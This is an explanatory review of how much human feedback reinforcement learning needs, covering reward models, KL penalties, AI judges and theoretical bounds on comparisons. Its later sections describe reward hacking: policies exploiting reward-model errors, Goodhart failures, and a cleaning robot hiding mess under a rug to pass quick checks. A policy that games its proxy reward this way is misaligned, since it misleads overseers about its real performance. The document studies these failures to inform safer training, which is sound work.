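# How much human feedback reinforcement learning needs, and whether simulated feedback can replace it over long training runs

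## Learning from human judgements, and what can stand in for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program using people's judgements of its behaviour to define success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn higher rewards in future. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for involving people, which is that designers often cannot write down a reward that captures what they want, and an agent that maximises a badly written one may score well without doing the job. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it.

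An agent may need thousands or millions of attempts to learn a task, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore use a model or a program to supply most of the judgements. It is still unclear how much human effort they need, and how long training can rely on the substitute alone before the results suffer.

### An agent in a maze

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) built a task in which an agent searches a maze for a treasure. The agent sees a top-down map of the ground it has explored so far and repeatedly picks the next point to walk to. Each attempt, or episode, lasts at most fifteen seconds. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step. These points are of little use to an agent that has never found the treasure, because it loses as many for walking in circles as for covering new ground. A person watching can see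 the difference immediately. In the experiment, the person rates the agent's performance moment by moment by moving a mouse across a rating window.

The true reward is a score for how well the agent does what people want. In the maze it is easy to state, since the agent should find the treasure quickly. Researchers like tasks with a known true reward because they can train an agent on human judgements and then check the result against it. No such score exists for how well an agent answers a question about grief.

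Zhang and colleagues added the person's ratings to the environment's points. In the more common form of the method, human judgements are the only source of reward, and training runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the developers record what it does.
2. People judge some of the recordings. Usually they see two and choose the better one, though they may also rate a single recording. Each judgement is a label.
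3. The developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a model, generally a neural network, that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a score.
4. The policy trains for many episodes with the reward model's score as its reward and nobody watching.
5. The developers record the new policy's behaviour, collect labels on it, refit the reward model and return to step 4. Some projects leave this step out.

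Kaufmann and colleagues see a practical advantage in keeping the reward model separate from the policy. The agent never has to wait for a person, and episodes without labels still help the policy, because the reward model can score them all. Step 5 is the expensive one. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how companies buy the labels. A vendor delivers them in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The labels should concern the outputs of the current model or a closely related one, so a developer cannot simply stockpile them.

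### From choices to scores

A choice between two recordings is not a number, so step 3 needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every behaviour has a hidden strength and that a judge prefers A to B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

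Suppose the reward model gives 2 to an episode in which the maze agent explored new corridors and 1 to an episode in which it circled. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts that people will choose the exploring episode with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a penalty, which for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the exploring episode and 1.31 if they pick the circling one, in which case fitting narrows or reverses the gap between the scores.

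As Lambert shows, only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. A reward model fitted to comparisons can rank two episodes but cannot show whether either is acceptable, because its scores have no natural zero. The formula also puts all judges on one scale and treats disagreement as noise. If half the labellers love a behaviour and half hate it, the fitted model predicts an even split, as it would if none of them could tell the difference.

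### How far the policy has moved

The labels describe the behaviour that people watched. As the policy learns, its behaviour changes, and the reward model has to score episodes less and less like the ones it was fitted to. This is called distribution shift. If training continues long enough, the policy may find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

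Researchers generally use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It averages, over the actions the new policy takes, the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under the new policy than under the old one. If P is an action's probability under the new policy and Q is its probability under the old one, KL divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

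If the starting policy turns left at a junction half the time and the trained policy turns left nine times in ten, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy would score zero. Ten junctions in a row, each with the same independent change, add up to 3.7 nats. KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies in the formula gives a different answer, 0.51 nats for the single junction.

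Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far the policy drifts. They subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score, so drift increases the total reward only if the score rises by more than the penalty. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 include such a penalty. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether the reward model misjudges the new outputs, so the penalty can be larger for a harmless change than for a harmful one.

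### Three kinds of simulated feedback

People take no part in step 4. If someone compares 500 pairs of maze episodes and the policy then trains for 50,000 episodes, the reward model supplies every score during that training, and the person's judgements affect the policy only through what the model learned from the 500 comparisons. Every reward model is therefore a partial substitute for people, and the standard method depends on one. The open questions are how long a reward model can run before it needs fresh labels, and whether those labels must come from people.

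Simulated feedback is feedback from a program or model instead of a person. It comes in three kinds, which fail in different ways.

A scripted teacher is a program that answers from a known reward function. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for the maze that rewards exploration while the treasure is out of sight and rewards getting closer once it is in view. They regard it as an upper bound on what their method could achieve, since it has neither the noise nor the delay of a human trainer. Scripted teachers are useful for research because they provide thousands of labels without human effort, and a researcher can add errors at a chosen rate. But someone who can write the script already has the reward function, so scripted teachers don't help with tasks where nobody can write one. Training with real people may also take more labels than training with a flawless teacher.

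A learned stand-in is a model trained to reproduce the feedback of a particular person or group. While the person in the maze experiment moves the mouse, a second neural network receives the same situations and actions and learns to predict the rating, with one in every five trajectories held back to check for overfitting. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for ten more. A learned stand-in is much like an ordinary reward model, since its predicted rating also serves as the reward, but the term refers to a model that replaces someone whose live feedback had been driving the training. The method assumes that the person rates actions in each situation by a fixed rule. However, Zhang and colleagues note that people's criteria often change during training, and a network that is frozen when the person leaves will keep using the criteria they had at that point.

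An AI judge is a general language model instructed to compare or grade outputs. The best-known early case is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. A language model receives a question, two candidate answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Its choices then serve as labels in the usual loop. Human effort moves from judging examples to writing principles. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost about $100,000 or more from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

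Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. If that is right, collecting more labels corrects human errors better than AI errors. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but a systematic preference, such as for the judge's own writing style, remains however many labels are collected, and the policy learns it. Lambert also says that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, and that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public.

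Whether any of these substitutes is good enough depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its feedback matches what the people would have said about the behaviour being judged. A substitute may have high fidelity on the clumsy early episodes it learned from and low fidelity on the skilled or strange ones that come later.

### Counting human effort

Some studies measure human effort in labels and others in hours or minutes, and it is hard to convert between the two. In the maze, for example, the person gives ten minutes of continuous rating and never makes a discrete choice. Time is the fairer unit when tasks differ in difficulty, since comparing two summaries of a novel yields one label, the same as comparing two fifteen-second episodes.

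For long training runs, the useful measure is the number of labels per step of experience. Suppose the maze agent trains for a million episodes. If 1,000 labels are enough however long training lasts, the rate is one label per thousand episodes and keeps falling as training continues. If the reward model stays accurate only with one fresh label per hundred episodes, it needs 10,000 labels, and that number doubles whenever the length of training doubles. If a study reports only the total for one length of training, readers can't tell which case applies.

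### Two meanings of "safely"

The claim that simulated feedback can safely replace people may mean that the true reward is no lower than some baseline. A weaker standard is that the policy ends up no worse than it was when human labelling stopped, and a stronger one is that it matches a policy that received human labels throughout. Both standards concern average reward, so occasional mistakes are acceptable if the policy generally behaves well.

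The claim may instead be that the agent never takes a forbidden action, during training or afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses this as safe exploration, with the example of a robot helicopter that must learn to avoid the ground without first crashing into it. A good average score can't support this claim. If the maze had an open stairwell and the stand-in wrongly approved one move in 10,000, it would make about a hundred wrong approvals over a million moves. A few of those could send the agent down the stairs and barely change the mean score.

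The two standards also call for different kinds of human work. People label recordings after the agent has already fallen. Their comparisons can place the fall far below every other outcome, but they cannot rule it out because comparisons have no zero point. To prevent the fall, someone or something has to judge the action before the agent takes it, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an exploring agent may attempt too many actions, or act too fast, for a person to check. They list some alternatives that need less human attention, such as exploring in simulation or confining the agent to a region where even the worst action is recoverable.

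### From TAMER to the problem of limited oversight

Researchers were modelling human trainers before language models made the idea famous. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone proposed a framework called Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They tested it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) with nine people who trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris and nineteen who trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Trainers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learned to predict this feedback for each possible action and took the action with the highest prediction, whether or not the trainer was still there. When the trainer pressed no key, the agent did not update its model, because the trainer might be distracted or gone.

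Training the Tetris agents took little human effort, and Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer at that point. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The best methods that learned without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

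TAMER therefore had a substitute for the absent person from the start, but it had little opportunity to do harm. The policy chose whatever the model predicted the trainer would like, so both model and policy stopped changing when the feedback stopped. In the modern training loop, the policy keeps training against the model after the people have left, and distribution shift can build up. Knox and Stone foresaw part of this problem when they conjectured, without testing it, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

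Amodei and colleagues named the general problem scalable oversight in 2016. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its reward would be how happy the user is after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training episode, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot could then earn its reward by sweeping the mess under a rug, even though it would fail the full inspection. They proposed studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. The agent might see the reward on random episodes or request it where it would be most informative, and the aim is to learn almost as fast as if it saw the reward every time. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing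 the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes in a simple control task. One solution they listed was to train a model to predict the reward for the remaining episodes. This is the approach behind the loop described above, which Christiano and colleagues applied to simulated robots and video games the following year.

The term has since acquired a second meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the 2016 definition, making good use of limited human oversight, and one from 2022, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly separates the cost of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. A larger budget helps with the first problem but may not help with the second. More hours of watching will yield better labels for the maze, but not for a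 computer program whose flaws none of the labellers can find.

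## What the mathematics says about the number of comparisons needed

Theorists simplify the training loop until they can prove how many comparisons it needs. An upper bound is a number of comparisons with which a particular method is almost sure to succeed. A lower bound is a number below which every method fails on at least some problems. Both usually leave out constant factors, so they are little help in planning a labelling budget, but they show how the number of comparisons grows as the task gets harder or the policy moves away from its starting point.

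### Estimating a reward from n comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, begin with single answers to single prompts. They describe each answer by a list of d numbers called its features, which for a language model could be the values in its last internal layer. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features. The learner knows the features but not the weights, and estimates the weights from n comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It fits the weights in the same way as developers fit a reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

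error in the weights ≤ c · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

Here c is a constant, and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The error falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features in the reward about doubles the number of comparisons required for the same accuracy.

The formula counts a mistake in one feature's weight only to the extent that the labelled pairs differed in that feature. If the two answers in every labelled pair were equally polite, the estimated weight on politeness could be far off and add nothing to the measured error, because the labels provide no evidence about that weight.

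### A policy that seeks out the errors

Training a policy on the estimate favors answers with a high estimated reward, including answers whose estimates are too high by mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which such a policy's reward falls short of the best action's by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above 1 collected in the same way.

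The maze gives a simpler case of the same failure. Suppose route A has a true score of 1, while route B and an untested shortcut both have 0. People compare A with B a million times and A with the shortcut once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the shortcut has a 27 per cent chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the fitting rule scores it above A, since this makes the one observed choice most probable, and the policy takes the shortcut and scores 1 less than it would on A. The average loss is 0.27, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

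The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels, works out the lowest reward that each policy could earn under any of them, and chooses the policy whose lowest reward is highest. One lucky win leaves the shortcut's worst plausible score very low, so the agent takes route A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy satisfies

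shortfall ≤ c · Λ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

The new symbol, Λ, measures how poor the coverage is. It is small when the labelled pairs varied a lot in the features that matter to the best policy, and it can be very large when they did not. The learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to Λ²d/(γ²ε²) to reduce the shortfall to ε. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below Λ√(d/n), so poor coverage limits every algorithm, including theirs. The upper bound also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. A pessimistic learner therefore does about as well as the best policy that its labels cover well, but it may miss a better one that they cover poorly.

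This calculation is impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty on KL divergence as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still lists handling reward uncertainty in language models among the field's significant challenges.

### Old labels and fresh ones

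Coverage changes during training if people keep labelling the new policy's outputs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this helps in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. To get their coverage number, C, they divide how much a combination of features varies in the target policy's outputs by how much it varies in the starting policy's outputs, and take the largest ratio over all combinations. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the two policies' parameters, though it can grow much more slowly.

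A learner that has labels only on the starting policy's outputs needs about C/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the target. One that collects each new batch on its current policy's outputs needs about C · ln(1/ε). With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs 2,300. The second needs fewer because each batch moves its policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the outputs that matter. This advantage can't continue to arbitrary precision, because when choices are noisy, the error in estimating a difference in scores from n comparisons shrinks only as 1/√n, even with perfect coverage.

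This is an argument for collecting fresh labels, step 5 of the training loop. However, the proof assumes that every label reflects the true preferences, with no error beyond the usual randomness of choice. An AI judge with a steady bias violates this assumption. Kim and colleagues themselves note that repeated training on one AI judge's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

### Reward range and episode length

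Comparisons are most informative when the two options are close. At a score gap of 5, people choose the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, and at a gap of 6 they do so 99.8 per cent of the time. It takes many comparisons to tell these rates apart. In the bounds of Zhu and colleagues this effect enters through γ:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB))

L is the largest possible size of an answer's features and B is the largest possible size of the weights, so every score lies between −LB and LB. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB is 1 and about 22,600 when LB is 5.

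It is not clear that the problem requires this many comparisons. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues confirms the roles of d, n and coverage, but it does not contain γ, so it does not show that the number must grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Work on algorithms that collect labels during training suggests that the number depends partly on the method. Chen and colleagues describe one algorithm whose upper bound on total loss contains the factor exp(2r + r/β), where r limits the size of the rewards and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 163,000. A later version samples answers differently and uses a different baseline policy. It avoids this exponential dependence when the number of actions is small, but its bound grows faster with the number of rounds.

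Episode length matters for the same reason. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies episodes of H steps, each earning between 0 and 1, so an episode's total lies between 0 and H. The number of comparisons in its bounds is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest increase in the probability of choosing an option per unit of reward. If people compare whole episodes under the Bradley-Terry model, α is of the order of η · exp(−ηH), where η is how sensitive their choices are to reward. With η = 1, going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies 1/α² by about 22,000. The most favourable sensitivity is η = 1/H, and 1/α² then grows only as H². If people can judge a step on its own, they can compare single steps instead of episodes. A step's reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the episode is, so the exponential factor need not appear.

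### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Wang and colleagues show that the number of labels often does not have to keep pace with the length of training. They place an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which keeps track of all the reward functions that still fit the labels. When the algorithm needs a reward for an episode, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how the episode compares with a fixed reference episode. If they agree, it supplies the reward without a new label. If they disagree, it has people compare the two episodes many times, converts the share of wins into a score, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

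The algorithm then needs no more episodes than it would if it could see the true reward. The number of human comparisons is at most about

d_R² / (α² g²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here g is the size of the reward errors that the algorithm can tolerate, and d_R, the eluder dimension, is roughly the number of times a new episode can surprise the learner before it has pinned down the reward function. The number of training episodes does not appear. If one algorithm takes a million episodes to reach a given standard and another takes a billion, and both tolerate the same reward errors, the limit on labels is the same, and labels per episode can fall towards zero.

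The limit may still be high. For a problem with S states and A actions in which people compare single steps, the bound is about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With SA = 100 and H = 10, the expression for comparisons is at least 160 times the one for episodes, since α is at most 1/4 in the standard Bradley-Terry model. Both expressions omit constants, so they are not forecasts, but they show that a label count independent of training length can exceed the number of episodes in a short run.

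The result also requires the interface to have the function that converts differences in reward into choice probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that without it, the best policy can be impossible to identify. The same can happen when judges are perfectly consistent. Suppose people always prefer route A to B and B to C. One policy always takes B, while another takes A or C with equal probability. The better policy depends on whether A's lead over B in reward is larger than B's lead over C, but perfectly consistent choices show only the order of the routes. When choices are noisy, how often each route wins also gives information about the size of the leads.

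People's preferences may also not fit any score, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. They find it by having two copies of the learner compete, with one comparison per round. In small problems where only the final state matters, the bound is about S²AH³/ε² for both episodes and comparisons. Because this method needs labels in proportion to experience, it loses the saving from the interface.

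*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) also presents an algorithm that requests a comparison only when it is uncertain, in this case when its uncertainty about a pair of answers exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it acts without asking and leaves the policy unchanged. Its bounds depend on the problem's difficulty, measured by the gap Δ, which is the smallest difference in true reward, across all prompts, between the best answer and a worse one to the same prompt. The algorithm needs at most about d²/Δ² comparisons however many rounds it runs, and it loses at most about d²/Δ in total reward over those rounds. With d = 10, the limit is about 10,000 comparisons for a gap of 0.1 and about a million for a gap of 0.01.

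The gap Δ is an awkward measure for language models. Among the vast number of possible answers, one is usually almost as good as the best, so Δ is tiny and the bound is enormous, even though choosing the runner-up would do no harm. The proof also sets the threshold using Δ, which a developer would not know in advance. For their experiment, Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Where the model was confident, it trained on its own predicted choice, so part of the feedback was simulated. This method performed as well as training on all the labels while using about half of them. However, a single experiment with a dataset of fixed size cannot show whether the number of labels needed stops growing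 in longer training.

### A ceiling on what M comparisons can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much M comparisons can raise a starting policy's reward, whatever method the learner uses.

The model has a large set of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. People compare M pairs of responses. The starting policy picks a relevant response without information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparison labels to pick a response, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K nats. Its gain is its average reward minus μ.

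Their Assumption 1 has two parts. Whoever selects the pairs does so without knowing the rewards or which responses the next prompt will make relevant. And whether a response is relevant has nothing to do with its reward or with the labels. The first part rules out choosing later pairs in the light of earlier answers, as an active learner would. Under these conditions, every possible policy satisfies

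gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget and the data each set a limit, and the lower of the two applies. The same formula holds whether people always choose the better response or make Bradley-Terry errors.

For the limit from the KL budget, the proof starts from the fact that the starting policy's reward is normally distributed around μ. A standard inequality from information theory restricts how far a policy K nats away can raise the average of any quantity f:

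new average of f ≤ K + ln(starting average of exp(f))

Let f be t · (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2, and dividing both sides by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant on average. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick either the best relevant response that people compared or an unlabelled one, which has an expected gain of zero. Let Z be the larger of these two gains. Since exp(tZ) cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials over all the candidates, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing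 the best t, as before, gives the limit σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

### How the labels grow with optimisation

Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, so p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3 and the ceiling is about 3.26σ. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is about 9.9 and the ceiling about 4.45σ. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by 37 per cent. The logarithm is also the useful limit on KL divergence, since optimising beyond 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons, or 9.9 nats with a million, cannot raise the ceiling.

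Rearranging the formula shows that K nats of optimisation require at least (exp(K) − 1)/(2p) comparisons. In this model, the minimum grows exponentially with K, by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional nat.

| Gain the ceiling allows | KL budget (nats) | Fewest comparisons, with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 4.5 | about 4,500 |
| 4σ | 8 | about 149,000 |
| 5σ | 12.5 | about 13.4 million |
| 6σ | 18 | about 3.3 billion |

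A learner may not be able to reach the ceiling. To show what a learner can achieve, Aouad and colleagues have people compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy draws about exp(K) of the relevant ranked responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). If people's choices are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well, given enough comparisons.

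The ratio of the ceiling to this floor approaches √2 if p stays fixed while M and K grow, but it is larger at realistic numbers. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the floor is about 2.3σ and the ceiling is 4.45σ. At 10,000 comparisons the floor does not apply, because the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which takes 80,000 comparisons at this p. The number of labels this construction needs to support K nats grows as exp(2K), while the ceiling shows only that exp(K) is necessary, so the requirement is exponential in K but the exponent is uncertain by a factor of two.

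Comparing every pair is also wasteful. Ranking 1,414 responses this way takes about a million comparisons, whereas an adaptive sorting method with error-free labels could do it with about 15,000. Adaptive collection might therefore bring a learner closer to the ceiling. It would not help the learner find better responses that nobody had compared, because each response's reward in this model is independent of the others.

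Independence between answers is the most important assumption here. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, every label gives information about all answers that share its features, so the number of comparisons grows with d and 1/ε², not exponentially with K, as long as coverage is good. Poor coverage can make the growth exponential again. If the trained policy gives an answer exp(K) times as often as the starting policy did, labellers who see only the starting policy's outputs will rarely see that answer. In the model of Kim and colleagues, fresh labels avoid much of this increase because judgements on one batch guide which answers the policy explores next. How steeply the need for labels rises therefore depends on how well judgements generalise from one answer to another, which the theorems take as an assumption.

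### The test on language models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward rises with the square root of KL divergence and then falls, but they gave no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues tested their own rule in a similar setup, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its scores as the true reward. A model of 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

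They evaluated each small reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The main test, best-of-N, selects the response that the small model scores highest among N. Increasing N increases the amount of optimisation, which reaches about 8 nats at N = 8,192. For each number of comparisons M, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any N, then fitted a linear function of √(ln M) to ten such peaks.

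With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.992), compared with an R² of 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. Over ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimisation method, R² for √(ln M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6 per cent of them, loosened the fit slightly, but the trend held.

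The results are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A straight line in ln M fitted almost as well as one in √(ln M), with R² of 0.990 in the main test, and fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons because √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly linear in ln M over that range. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models with error-free labels.

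The experiment also departs from the theory. In the theorem, labels give no information about responses outside the dataset, so a policy choosing among entirely new responses would gain nothing. Every response in the evaluation was new, yet the small reward models still picked out good ones. They must have generalised from the labelled responses, and the theory represents such generalisation only loosely, through p. The true rewards were not normally distributed either, and all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The same kind of curve appeared anyway, so it may have a cause other than the one in the proof.

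This test used no human labels and involved no policy training. Best-of-N selects among responses a fixed model has already written, and the alternative method only reweights them. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences, policy training and adaptive collection to future work.

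## How an error in the feedback model becomes an error in the policy

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but a policy trained on it may still do badly. The outcome depends on which behaviour the remaining errors affect and how strongly training pushes the policy towards it. The same is true of a learned stand-in or an AI judge. Researchers call any such substitute for the true reward a proxy.

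### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers to a question. One answer is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and the other 999 have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores those 999 correctly but gives the worthless answer a 2. Its average error across all the answers is 0.002, which would look excellent in a test. But training the policy to maximise this score makes it always give the worthless answer, so its average true reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.

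This policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A policy that always gave the best answer would have the same value, so KL divergence does not distinguish them.

A penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy helps if its weight, β, is right. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(score/β).

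| Penalty weight β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of worthless answers | Average score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 6% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1/5 | 2.6 | 43% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 1/10 | 6.9 | 99.5% | 2.00 | under 0.01 |

The score rises with every row of the table, while the true reward peaks at about 0.68 and then collapses. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell where the true reward peaked.

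Whether human labels would reveal the problem depends on when people gave them. Someone who checks 100 of the 1,000 answers before training has a 10 per cent chance of including the worthless one, but anyone who checks the trained policy's output will see it immediately. If the reward model overrated fifty worthless answers by different amounts, though, the policy would switch to the next one each time the top one was corrected, and the repair could take fifty rounds.

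### Random and systematic error

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. Once developers freeze the reward model, however, even a chance error in an answer's score recurs every time the policy gives that answer. Training then favours answers whose scores are too high by chance.

Errors in the feedback model need not make the policy worse. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of a rise in score that is real equals the variance of the true rewards divided by the sum of the two variances. When the variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. Random error of this kind reduces the gain but does not turn it into a loss. Systematic error can cause a loss, because training may increase a feature that the feedback model overrates, such as length, at the expense of what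 people want.

Developers can hold back some human labels and use them to measure the feedback model's errors on the kind of answers people labelled. This test reveals little about answers that the starting policy almost never gives, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards such answers, as Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

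### Low training error, high regret

Regret is the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the trained policy. In the 1,000-answer example, regret is 1, the largest possible value.

A small enough average error guarantees low regret. For the policy to choose an answer worth v over the best one, worth 1, the feedback model's errors on those two answers must add up to at least 1 − v. With 1,000 equally likely answers, an average error below 0.0001 means the errors total less than 0.1, so regret is also below 0.1. With a million answers, the average error would have to be below 0.0000001 for the same guarantee.

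In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a given environment and distribution of training data, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model reaches that level and still produces a policy with high regret. They find that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Test accuracy alone therefore does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise.

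### Rare, extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as the true reward plus an error, and find that whether a KL penalty fails completely depends on how common very large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Under the starting policy, an error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this to once in a hundred adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers gains at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. With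 larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting one and has almost the same true reward, so its higher score reflects almost no real improvement. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them.

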